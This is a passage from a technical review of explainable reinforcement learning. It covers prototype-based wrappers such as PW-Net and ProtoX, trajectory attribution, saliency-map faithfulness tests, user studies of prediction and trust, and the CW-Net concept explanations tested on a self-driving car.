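The energy plant's prototypes are also lists of numbers, but an operator can understand "high price, little sun, full battery" at once because each prototype contains only a few quantities with familiar meanings.

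Pictures also leave out information. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Borzillo and colleagues used four frames for each prototype. A drawing of a walking robot in its prototype pose wouldn't show how fast its joints are moving, and the right command often depends on that speed.

Dobravec and Žabkar extend the example to a stretch of time. They divide the agent's recorded trajectories into clusters and use the most central trajectory of each as a prototype. At each step, the wrapper compares the recent history with these prototypes and computes the next action from the similarity scores. They tested this on a simulation of a real Slovenian electricity network, in which an agent controls solar panels and batteries at seven customers to keep the voltage within limits. Each of the three prototypes covered one day, and one showed high voltages around midday,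 when solar output peaks. Over 20 episodes, the original agent averaged 221.8, PW-Net 220.7 and the temporal version 211.5.

The temporal version lost about 5% of the return, although scores varied considerably between episodes. Its explanations show how a situation developed, which an example of a single state cannot do. However, they tend to leave out rare emergencies, because the clustering selects common patterns. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge this and suggest adding rare but critical situations as prototypes.

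Explanations can sometimes use words instead of pictures. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) developed CW-Net, a wrapper that explains a driving system through concepts people understand, and ran it on a real self-driving car.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

All these wrappers measure similarity in a space that a neural network learned, so even a person who can picture the prototype may not see why the network matched an input to it.

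Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this problem for ProtoPNet. They argue that its explanations make sense only if the network rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person would, and they tested both directions of this condition on photographs of birds.

First, they took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then searched for a change to the pixels that would lower the match score at the head and raise it at the stomach. No pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice. The network then matched the prototype head to the stomach, with an even higher score than before. It still identified the species correctly, so a check of its accuracy would not have revealed the wrong match.

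In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary image compression instead of searching for a way to fool the network. They saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen when images come from different sources. When they later showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, the scores fell sharply, although the birds looked almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations had pointed to parts of birds and did not reveal this.

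Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but don't reject them. They found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta and colleagues (2023) accept that the gap exists and propose that it arises because earlier prototype networks encourage meaningful similarity only at the level of whole classes. ProtoPNet, for example, isn't trained to give similar vectors to patches that look alike.

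If that explanation is right, it applies to policies too. The first stage of Vamshi and Yang's method draws states together when the agent takes the same action in them, even if the states look different. PW-Net's projections are also learned only from the agent's commands. Neither Vamshi and Yang nor Borzillo and colleagues repeated the head or compression tests on an agent.

This could mislead someone about the car that brakes by speed alone. A projection trained to reproduce the car's brake force need not preserve the distance to an obstacle. Suppose the prototype for braking is a picture of a car at 20 m/s, 21 m from an obstacle. A car at the same speed with 200 m of clear road could match it perfectly. A person who saw the prototype next to a similar scene would wrongly conclude that the agent brakes for obstacles.

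The remedies for image classifiers are also harder to apply to PW-Net. A developer can retrain ProtoPNet's encoder on altered images and accept slightly lower accuracy, but PW-Net's encoder belongs to the agent, so retraining it would change the policy that the user wanted to explain.

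## Learning prototypes from recorded behaviour

*ProtoX* avoids this problem by training its own encoder, so it needs only a recording of what the agent saw and did, whereas PW-Net needs the agent's network. It learns by behaviour cloning from 30,000 state-action pairs, without querying the agent or running the game, so a developer could use it on another company's agent or on one that no longer runs. But ProtoX is a separate model, so, like PW-Net, it explains the agent only to the extent that its actions match the agent's.

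### Frames that look alike and frames that call for the same action

Appearance is a poor guide to the right action in a game, whereas two photographs of the same bird species usually look alike. In Super Mario Bros., the last frame in which Mario runs toward a pipe is almost identical to the next one, in which the agent makes him jump. The agent also jumps to get past both pipes and holes, although these obstacles look nothing alike.

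Ragodos and colleagues, who developed ProtoX, distinguish visual similarity from scenario similarity. A scenario is a set of states in which the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. A model that used only visual similarity would confuse the frames just before and just after the agent decides to jump. But with scenario similarity alone, it could match a state to a picture that looks nothing like it, and users would not trust the match.

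The recordings contain the agent's actions but not its reasons for them. ProtoX can learn that the agent jumps at both the pipe and the hole, but a person still has to look at the matched frames and decide whether it jumps for the same reason in both cases.

### Training the encoder on time and action

Nobody has labelled which frames look alike, so ProtoX infers it from time. Frames a few steps apart usually look similar, and frames from different parts of a level usually don't. Each training example is a set of four frames, called a quadruplet:

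- an anchor $s$
- a positive $s^+$, close to the anchor in time and with the same action
- a near negative $s^-$, also close in time but with a different action
- a distant negative $s^{--}$, from another part of the episode

Let $D(x,y)$ be the squared distance between two frames after encoding. The encoder's training minimises

$$\max\bigl(D(s,s^+) - D(s,s^-) + m_1,\,0\bigr) + \max\bigl(D(s,s^+) - D(s^-,s^{--}) + m_2,\,0\bigr)$$

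together with the usual loss of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ set how large the differences in distance must be.

Suppose both margins are 1, the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor, and the near negative is at 1.2. The first term is then 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3, so training moves the positive closer or pushes the near negative away. This teaches the encoder to separate the frame before a jump from the frame where the jump begins. If the two negatives are at a squared distance of 4 from each other, the second term is zero. The formula does not include the distance between the anchor and the distant negative, so a single quadruplet does not force them apart.

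### Letting a pipe resemble a hole

After this stage the encoder stays fixed. For a frame in which Mario jumps over a hole, the 30 nearest frames all show him jumping over a hole. To bring in scenario similarity, ProtoX adds a linear layer $A$ after the encoder and trains it to predict the agent's actions. A penalty keeps the layer close to an isometry, a transformation that leaves all distances unchanged:

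$$\lVert A^\top A - I\rVert^2$$

With this layer in place, the 30 nearest frames also include jumps over a green pipe.

The two aims conflict. If $A^\top A$ differs from the identity matrix $I$ by at most 0.2, the layer can shrink a distance by no more than about 11%. It can change which frames are nearest when several were almost equally far away, but it can't bring together two frames that were far apart. The penalty weight therefore determines how much visual similarity ProtoX trades for scenario similarity, and the developer has to tune it.

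### Prototype projection and merging

ProtoX learns several prototypes for each action and compares a state with all of them. The similarity between a state and a prototype at distance $d$ is $\exp(-0.05\,d)$. Each action's evidence is a weighted sum of the similarities, and ProtoX chooses the action with the most evidence. Unlike PW-Net, ProtoX learns these weights.

Suppose Mario stands in front of a pipe, and this situation is at an invented distance of 10 from a pipe prototype, 20 from a hole prototype and 40 from an open-ground prototype. The similarities, also invented, are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. If the pipe and hole prototypes each have a weight of 10 toward jumping, and the open-ground prototype has the same weight toward running, jumping scores 9.7 and running scores 1.4. The hole prototype contributes more than a third of the evidence for jumping over the pipe.

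The training loss includes ProtoPNet's two attraction and separation terms, with the agent's action in place of the bird species. Another term keeps every prototype close to some recorded state. Every 25 passes through the data, ProtoX projects each prototype onto the nearest recorded state, as ProtoPNet does with image regions.

Many prototypes end up on the same recorded state. ProtoX merges these duplicates and combines their weights, which leaves the evidence unchanged because identical prototypes always have identical similarities. In level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros., merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17, few enough that a person can look through the pictures in a minute or two.

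### Agreement with the agent

Ragodos and colleagues tested ProtoX on Pong, the submarine game Seaquest and two Mario levels. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network on the same recordings without prototypes. They also measured agreement at flip points, which are states where the agent's action differs from its previous one:

| | Prototypes after merging | All states: ProtoX | Ordinary network | Flip points: ProtoX | Ordinary network |
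|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Mario 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mario 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

Flip points are the harder test because the action changes even though the frame barely does. Users are also most likely to ask about these moments. The prototypes reduced agreement by an average of 3 percentage points over all states and by about 5 at flip points, where ProtoX was wrong 13% of the time in Seaquest, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. Ragodos and colleagues say they took 10,000 flip points from a test set of 10,000 states. That would require the agent to change its action at every step, so the true number must be smaller or the states must come from elsewhere.

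All the test states come from the agent's own play, so the results don't show how ProtoX would perform if it controlled the game and its errors compounded. The test may also be easy, because a Mario level has the same layout every time and a skilled agent's test runs probably contain many frames nearly identical to the training frames. Each result comes from a single training run.

ProtoX agreed with the agent far more often than VIPER, the decision-tree method, which matched it in 45% of states in Pong and 31% in Seaquest. This is weak evidence that prototypes are better than trees. VIPER can't use raw images, so Ragodos and colleagues extracted features such as the ball's coordinates by hand, and the tree lacked any information they left out. VIPER's training also gives little weight to states where the choice of action hardly matters, so it isn't designed to maximize agreement. The ordinary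 network is a fairer comparison because it received the same frames as ProtoX.

### Shooting at nothing

In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and comes up for oxygen. One prototype for firing shows a missile heading toward an enemy at the right edge of the screen, which is easy to understand. But the agent has also learned to fire before an enemy appears, so that the missile is already on its way when the enemy arrives. ProtoX therefore also learned prototypes in which the submarine fires with no target in view.

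Such a prototype is accurate, since the agent does fire in those states. But the agent fires in anticipation of an event that has not happened yet, so a picture of the current state cannot show why it fires. More prototypes or a better encoder would not help. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that a user needs to know the game to make sense of these examples. A developer who still has the recording could play it for a second or two past the prototype to see the enemy arrive, but Ragodos and colleagues did not try this.

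People can also read too much into a prototype. Ragodos and colleagues explain one prototype for moving up by saying that the submarine has rescued divers and has no enemies in front of it, so it can safely surface. To check what a prototype stands for, they overlaid the 60 most similar states. These states shared the submarine's position but varied in oxygen level and number of rescued divers. The explanation about divers therefore came from people who knew the game, and the similar states don't confirm it.

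### The Mario agent that never jumps

To test whether prototypes can help diagnose mistakes, Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps, so the first Goomba (an enemy) always kills it. They then trained a ProtoX model on recordings of this agent. For the frame in which Mario runs into the Goomba, the most similar prototype was a frame from the start of the level, where the path is clear. This means the agent treats a path with an enemy on it like an empty one.

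They then covered the prototype one patch at a time and measured how much its similarity to the input changed. Only the sky seemed to matter, so they concluded that the agent fails because it looks only at the sky. For a good agent's ProtoX, the same frame matched a prototype in which Mario jumps up at a brick to kill a Goomba, and the area around him mattered most.

The match with the empty path is a fair description of what the bad agent does. The conclusion about the sky is too strong, because the patches measure ProtoX's similarity score and not the agent's network. If an agent runs right in almost every recorded state, ProtoX can copy its behaviour using any part of the picture, including the sky. To find out what the agent responds to, a developer would have to cover parts of the agent's input, which requires access to the agent.

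### Prototypes for stretches of behaviour

A stretch of behaviour could solve the Seaquest problem, since it can show both the shot and the enemy's arrival. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) had already applied the same idea to classifying sequences. It introduced ProSeNet, which turns a whole sequence into one vector and compares it with prototype sequences. The comparison becomes hard to follow when the sequence is long. A restaurant reviewer may complain about the wait, praise the food and then complain about the waiter, so a reader can't easily tell why the review resembles another long one.

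Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, matched each sentence to its own prototype instead. Their model, ProtoryNet, works as follows:

1. Encode each sentence as a vector.
2. Find the most similar prototype, which is a real sentence from the training data, and set the similarity to all the others to zero.
3. Feed the results in order to an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of what came before.
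4. Predict the label of the whole text from the LSTM's output.

The resulting series of prototypes is called a prototype trajectory. In one negative review, the sentence in which the customer "used to LOVE this place" matched the prototype "I love this place", with a sentiment score of 0.97 out of 1. The next sentence, about terrible service, matched "Food was terrible", with a score of 0.01. The remaining two sentences also matched complaints. A reader can see where the tone changes, although the match for the service complaint shares only its sentiment, since it is about food.

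ProtoryNet's accuracy averaged 92.7% on six sets of reviews, compared with 88.4% for ProSeNet and 94.5% for DistilBERT, a standard language model without prototypes. Hong and colleagues removed prototypes that the model rarely used, leaving between 7 and 23 of the original 200 with no loss of accuracy. The 111 people surveyed picked the same prototype as the model more often for ProtoryNet than for ProSeNet.

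Hong and colleagues also tried to show that sentence order matters. They replaced the LSTM with simpler models, and accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 96.2% to 92.3% with a decision tree and to 80.2% with a plain average of the sentiment scores. However, the simpler models received only those scores, while the LSTM also received information about which prototype each sentence had matched, which could explain some of the difference. Shuffling the sentences would have tested the effect of order more directly.

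This is harder to use on a policy for two reasons. Full stops divide a review into sentences, but nothing marks where one of an agent's manoeuvres ends and the next begins. A review also gets a single label at the end, while an agent must choose an action at every step. The temporal version of PW-Net addresses the second problem by comparing the recent history with its prototypes at each step, but it can match only what has already happened, and in the Seaquest case the useful part of the example comes after the shot.

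### Tracing a decision to past trajectories

Neither frames nor stretches of the bad Mario agent's play can show why it never learned to jump. For that, one has to look at its training. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, explain a decision by the experiences that taught it. They look for a small set of training trajectories without which the agent would have decided differently. Their method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment:

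1. Encode each trajectory as a vector with a sequence model.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. Summarise the whole dataset as one vector, and do the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. Leave out one cluster at a time and train a new agent on the rest, with all other settings unchanged.
5. For the state in question, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original's. If several are tied, choose the one whose dataset changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster it never saw.

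In a small grid world with lava, the method attributed the agent's move right partly to trajectories that never came near its square. A prototype method that searches for similar states would have missed them. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the recordings into 30-step pieces for Seaquest and 25-step pieces for the half-cheetah, and gave the clusters names such as "filling in oxygen" and "taking long forward strides".

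The results for the retrained agents vary widely:

| | Clusters | States in which a retrained agent chose a different action | Retrained agents with a higher estimated return than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 10 | 2–14% | 0 |
| Seaquest | 8 | 90–94% | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | – (continuous actions) | 3 |

Deshmukh and colleagues state that the original agent did at least as well as every retrained one in all three environments, but the last column contradicts this. A bigger problem is that in Seaquest, on average, more than seven of the eight retrained agents disagreed with the original in a given state, so leaving out almost any cluster changed the decision. There is then little basis for attributing the decision to one cluster, and the tie-break can decide the result. The two clusters whose removal changed the dataset least received 31% and 26% of all attributions, more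 than any others. Removing a random set of trajectories of the same size would be a useful control, but the paper reports none.

They also report that a second training algorithm led to similar attributions in Seaquest. This is poor evidence that the method is consistent, because the eight disagreement rates are identical for both algorithms to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for separately trained agents.

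Ten people who knew the grid world chose the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the work in the same three environments. Its results supported the method, but people found the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex ones.

Leaving out data is more complicated when an agent collects its own. Without an early experience, the agent would have acted differently and recorded different experiences afterwards, so one can't simply delete a trajectory and keep the rest. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes a form of data attribution for this online setting.

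### Where to cut a trajectory

Segments with a fixed length of 30 steps can split a manoeuvre or join two together. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn the boundaries from the data. A network maps recent states and actions to one of a limited number of codes. The method then groups the codes into behaviours, such as crossing lava or approaching a goal, and starts a new segment when the behaviour changes.

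Rishav and colleagues train a separate imitator on the segments of each behaviour. To explain an action, they pick the imitator whose action is closest to the agent's. This avoids retraining the agent for every cluster, but it shows only which behaviour the action resembles, not which experience caused it.

The groups are not always meaningful. Two of the Seaquest behaviours have the same label, "Exploration Variety", and a third is called "Transition stage". The printed grouping formula links codes more strongly the further apart they are, although the text says that similar codes should go together. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

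### TREX

Rewards often combine conflicting goals, such as moving fast and saving energy. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the user states how much each goal matters, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts trajectory attribution to find which behaviours produce a given trade-off.

They record a trained expert for 25 episodes at each setting of the preferences, cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and cluster the pieces. They then train one imitator on all the pieces and another without each cluster, and compare the returns for each goal. Here are the results for a half-cheetah that values speed and energy saving equally:

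| Cluster left out | Return for speed | Return for energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| 0: short, slow hops | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| 1: long, fast strides | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| 2: long, fast strides | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

Without the slow hops of cluster 0, the robot ran faster and used more energy, as one would expect. Leaving out cluster 2 had the opposite effect, which also makes sense. The result for cluster 1 is surprising, because the robot became faster after training without a set of fast strides. Rajapakse and colleagues don't discuss this. They also reverse the result for cluster 0 in their discussion, saying that its removal saved energy and reduced speed.

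They rank the clusters by how strongly their removal shifts the balance between the goals. With preferences $w_1$ and $w_2$ and relative losses of return $\Delta R^1$ and $\Delta R^2$, the score is

$$\lvert w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2\rvert$$

The highest scores are 0.49 for the half-cheetah, 0.42 for a four-legged robot and 0.36 for a swimming robot. But the half-cheetah figures appear to leave out the preferences. With the preferences included, the half-cheetah's score is 0.24, the lowest of the three.

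Another difficulty is that TREX explains the imitators, which can differ considerably from the expert. For the swimming robot with equal preferences, the return for speed was 130 for the expert, 100 for the full imitator, and 126 for an imitator trained without cluster 2. TREX attributes this 26% increase to the missing behaviour, but the increase is smaller than the gap between the full imitator and the expert, and it brings the imitator closer to the expert, which is the agent the user wants to understand.

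When the half-cheetah put three times as much weight on speed as on energy, removing any one cluster changed neither return by more than 5%. Some of the six behaviours may still matter, because TREX leaves out only one cluster at a time. If two clusters contain similar strides, an imitator can learn from one what it would have learned from the other. Leaving out pairs of clusters would reveal this overlap, but would take 15 more training runs for this one setting, as many as Rajapakse and colleagues needed for all three settings of the half-cheetah.

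## Testing whether the explanation is faithful and useful

A wrong explanation can look sensible. When Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped two coordinates in the Taxi game, they found a convincing reason for the resulting incorrect numbers. Researchers therefore need tests that don't depend on how plausible an explanation seems. Some tests, which need no human participants, check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the agent's choices. Others check whether it is useful, usually by asking people to predict what the agent will do.

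### Scrambling the agent's weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Parameter randomisation, also called a sanity check, tests this. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, computes the explanation again and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer too, and continues until the whole network is random. If the explanation still looks much the same, it can't be describing what the agent learned, because none of that learning is left.

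Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, took this test from research on image classifiers and applied it to agents that play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The agents used DQN, an algorithm that estimates a Q-value for every action. The explanations were saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of a game frame matters. The benchmark compared five methods that alter parts of the frame and record how the agent's output changes:

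- **Occlusion Sensitivity** slides a square of a single colour, such as black, across the frame.
- **Noise Sensitivity** blurs one small circle at a time.
- **RISE** hides many random parts of the frame at once and averages the results.
- **SARFA** looks for pixels that matter specifically to the chosen action.
- **LIME** hides superpixels. Huber and colleagues tested three variants, which use different algorithms to divide the frame into superpixels.

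The test used 1,000 states from each game. Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and SARFA passed because their maps changed considerably as the weights became random.

Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. The method adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. Blurring an important object changes the signals inside the network, and even a random output layer turns those signals into a change in some action's output. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made hardly any difference.

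The result for LIME depends on which of Huber and colleagues' three similarity measures is used. LIME's maps for the trained and random networks differed, as they should, when compared by rank correlation and structural similarity, but remained very similar by the third measure, which compares the edges in the maps.

This probably doesn't mean that LIME's explanations are unrelated to what the agent has learned. LIME divides a frame into superpixels before it queries the agent, so the segments are the same for any network. Every pixel in a segment gets the same weight, which leaves a hard edge wherever two segments with different weights meet. The weights can change completely while these edges stay in place. Anyone running this test on LIME should therefore compare the segments' weights rather than the pictures. The problem doesn't arise for an agent that reads a list of sensor values, because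 that input isn't divided into segments.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the agent's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Insertion curves

An insertion curve tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the agent's choice of action. The tester covers the whole frame, then uncovers it a few pixels at a time, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest. After each step, the tester records the agent's output for the action it chose when given the full frame. If the ranking is good, the output recovers quickly and the area under the curve is large.

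An invented agent moves left with probability 0.2 when the frame is covered, 0.7 when it can see the ball, and 0.9 when it can see both the ball and the paddle. Seeing the paddle alone leaves the probability at 0.2, and nothing else affects it. If an explanation ranks the ball first, then the paddle, the score and the wall, uncovering them in that order gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.85. The reverse order gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, which average about 0.38.

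Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They covered the frames in two ways, with black and with random colours, and measured two outputs. The Q-value, which they divided by its value for the complete frame, mostly reflects how good the agent's situation is. The advantage is the difference between the value of the chosen action and the value of the state, so it comes closer to explaining the choice. They also tested a random map as a baseline. Here are some of the results, where higher is better:

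| Game, output and covering | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | LIME variants | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, Q-value, random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |
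| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 5.80 to 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

No method did well on every version of the test. When the covering was black, the three LIME variants beat the random map on both outputs in all four games. When it used random colours, they beat the random map in only 8 of 24 comparisons, six of them in Breakout. Scores also varied between states, with standard deviations often as large as the averages.

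LIME's segments complicate this test too. The tester uncovers the highest-ranked segment first but has to uncover the pixels within it in random order. A small ball in a large segment therefore appears only gradually, even if LIME correctly ranked that segment first.

How the test covers pixels matters because a method scores best when it hides them in the same way. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion Sensitivity from black squares to grey ones, its Q-value score in Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used random colours, but its scores with black covering fell to roughly the level of a random map. Black is close to the background colour in most of these games, so it tends to remove objects, while random colours produce images unlike any in the game. As with the impossible speeds in the braking example, the result depends partly on how the agent responds to states that never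 occur.

This effect may explain some of the high scores. If the area under the curve is an average over the steps, a Q-value score of 3.08 means the agent valued the partly covered frames about three times as highly as the complete one. It would be odd to treat this as a faithful account of what the agent values in the real frame.

SARFA was generally best for explaining the advantage, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were better suited to the Q-value. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score display. The score helps predict how well the agent is doing but has little to do with whether to move left or right, which is SVERL's distinction between prediction and behaviour. A map that is correct about the Q-value would therefore mislead a user who wants to know why the agent acted.

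### Test cases with known answers

Since the Atari benchmark, several researchers have avoided artificial coverings by testing explanations where they already know the correct answer. Examples include the small Mastermind game, Zhang and colleagues' hand-written agents, and Shah and Mahale's artificial chains. The results are clear because an explanation either recovers the known answer or doesn't. But small games and hand-written programs are much simpler than a large trained network, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on the agent being explained. A developer can reject a method that fails such a test, but a method that passes still needs testing on the real agent before the developer relies on it.

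### On which states to measure fidelity

Fidelity is an average over a set of states, so the score can depend heavily on which states are chosen. Suppose a car brakes in 2% of the states it visits. A surrogate that never predicts braking would match the car's policy in 98% of those states, but it would be wrong in every state where the car braked, so it couldn't explain why the car did so.

The states used to test a surrogate should depend on its purpose. If it explains recorded decisions, the states should be sampled in proportion to how often the agent visits them. If it forecasts a whole run, they should be the states the surrogate itself reaches. The test states should come from runs that weren't used to fit the surrogate, because neighbouring frames of the same run are almost identical and the surrogate could have memorised them. The developer should also report how often the surrogate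 agrees with the agent for each action and at flip points, where the agent's action changes.

If an explanation is meant to warn people about failures, the test needs to include unusual states in which the agent fails, because an average over ordinary runs would include few of them.

A small selection of states can also give misleading results. Huber and colleagues needed ten states to represent 1,000 while they tuned their methods' settings. They ranked 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity on all 1,000 Pac-Man states, then checked which selections of ten gave a similar ranking. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks states to give an overview of the agent's behaviour, produced good selections only when it had to choose states that were very different from each other. Otherwise its selections did worse than ten random states.

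### Ratings of PolicyExplainer

Faithfulness tests don't show whether a person can use an explanation. Asking people what they think of it doesn't show this either, because they may simply like how it looks.

The study of PolicyExplainer relied on such ratings. The ten students used it on decisions in the Taxi game and took 40 to 59 seconds on average to say they had understood an explanation. Mishra and colleagues had planned to compare these times with those for the text-based tool, but too many attempts with the text ended early. All ten also gave PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for increasing their trust in the agent, though higher trust is an improvement only if that trust is warranted.

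People can easily read too much into a correct explanation. The taxi agent's policy was a table that listed the best action for each state, so the agent did not consider some features and ignore others. The decision tree correctly summarised a pattern in this table as a rule about the destination. But one student said that the taxi ignores the destination until it has picked up the passenger, and compared this with how a human would think.

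### Asking people to predict the agent

Prediction is a better test because it has right and wrong answers. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots, then asked them to predict the robots' actions in new environments. One robot delivered packages and had to balance short routes against mud and recharging stations. Mud appeared as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons, so people couldn't answer from common sense and had to learn what the robot preferred.

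Participants learned from demonstrations of the robot's behaviour, with regular tests and feedback. Some also saw incorrect demonstrations and had to correct them. Narayan found that correcting these mistakes and explaining their reasoning aloud helped people remember the policy over time. Those who tried to work out what the robot was being rewarded for made the best predictions.

Disguising the features would also improve tests of other explanations. Most people already expect a car to slow down for a bend, so they can predict this without learning anything from a prototype.

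### Prototypes and unfamiliar roads

Kenny and colleagues also tested PW-Net with people and found that it improved task performance and trust calibration compared with standard explanation methods and an agent without explanations. Trust calibration means trusting the agent when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, which is a better goal than increasing trust.

Vamshi and Yang later tested their automatically selected prototypes with two groups of 25 people. One group saw pictures of the prototypes for the Car Racing agent. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of the same 20 scenes. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, where the agent drove safely. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and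 red obstacles, where it failed.

The two groups rated the familiar scenes similarly. In the unfamiliar scenes, the group without an explanation tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes rated it more accurately. More accurate ratings are useful because they help people recognize a likely failure before it happens.

It is unclear why people improved, though, because all the familiar scenes were safe and all the unfamiliar ones were failures. People could have answered every question correctly by checking whether the scene looked like the ordinary game, which the prototypes make easy by showing what the ordinary game looks like. This would work even if the agent did not base its decisions on similarity to the prototypes. A control group that saw random frames from the ordinary game would show whether the choice of prototypes matters. The test should also include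 unfamiliar scenes that the agent handles well and familiar ones in which it fails.

Vamshi and Yang also asked participants how well each prototype represented its action. People rated the automatic and human-chosen prototypes about equally for accelerating, and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings show that the pictures made sense to people, but not that the network used them the way people imagined.

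### CW-Net on a real car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) replaces PW-Net's individual examples with general concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tested it on a car from the company Motional.

The car's original planner scores 146 possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the scoring layer with a classifier that estimates the probability of each concept for each path, and a new layer that scores the path using only these probabilities. Training uses concept-labeled scenes and the original planner's choices, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, CW-Net's driving results differed from the original planner's by less than 1%.

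On a private track, the researchers recorded what safety drivers thought before and after they considered the explanations. Three unplanned events stood out:

- **The parked cars.** The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but CW-Net indicated that the car was close to other vehicles. When the driver moved it away from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on, it continued.
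- **The traffic cone.** The car kept stopping beside a cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.
- **The cyclist.** The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to start self-driving at lower speeds. An analysis later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and chose paths that would have hit them. A separate emergency system had stopped the car.

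The cyclist case shows how an explanation can help even when the car behaves well. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the driver wrongly assumed that the car stopped because it had detected the cyclist. Anyone who judged the planner by the car's safe stops would have trusted it too much.

### What CW-Net's concepts guarantee

The scoring layer uses only the concept probabilities, so they determine the car's choice of path. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations causally faithful. As with PW-Net, this claim applies to the wrapped planner, not the original one.

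The guarantee also covers only the probabilities, not whether their concept names are accurate. On held-out scenes, the classifier's average precision was 23%, so when it reported a concept, that concept was usually absent. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.82 for driving slowly and close to zero for cyclists. Yet the car drove about as well as before, so the probabilities probably carry information about driving that the names don't describe. Training encourages this because the classifier has to help reproduce the planner's choices as well as match the labels.

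Kenny and colleagues argue that a classifier's poor accuracy can be informative because it may reveal something that the planner can't distinguish. A separate analysis of the planner confirmed this for the cyclist. That analysis was necessary because a low probability on the screen could also mean that the planner has the information and the classifier has failed to extract it.

The evidence from the other two events has similar gaps. Removing the cone showed that it wasn't necessary for the stop, but not that the planner had mistaken something for a vehicle. Another feature of that location could have both raised the probability and caused the stop. For the parked cars, the researchers used a different version of CW-Net, in which the classifier runs alongside the original scoring layer and has no influence on the decision. That version's design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, so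 the evidence comes from what happened when the driver moved the car.

### The larger CW-Net studies

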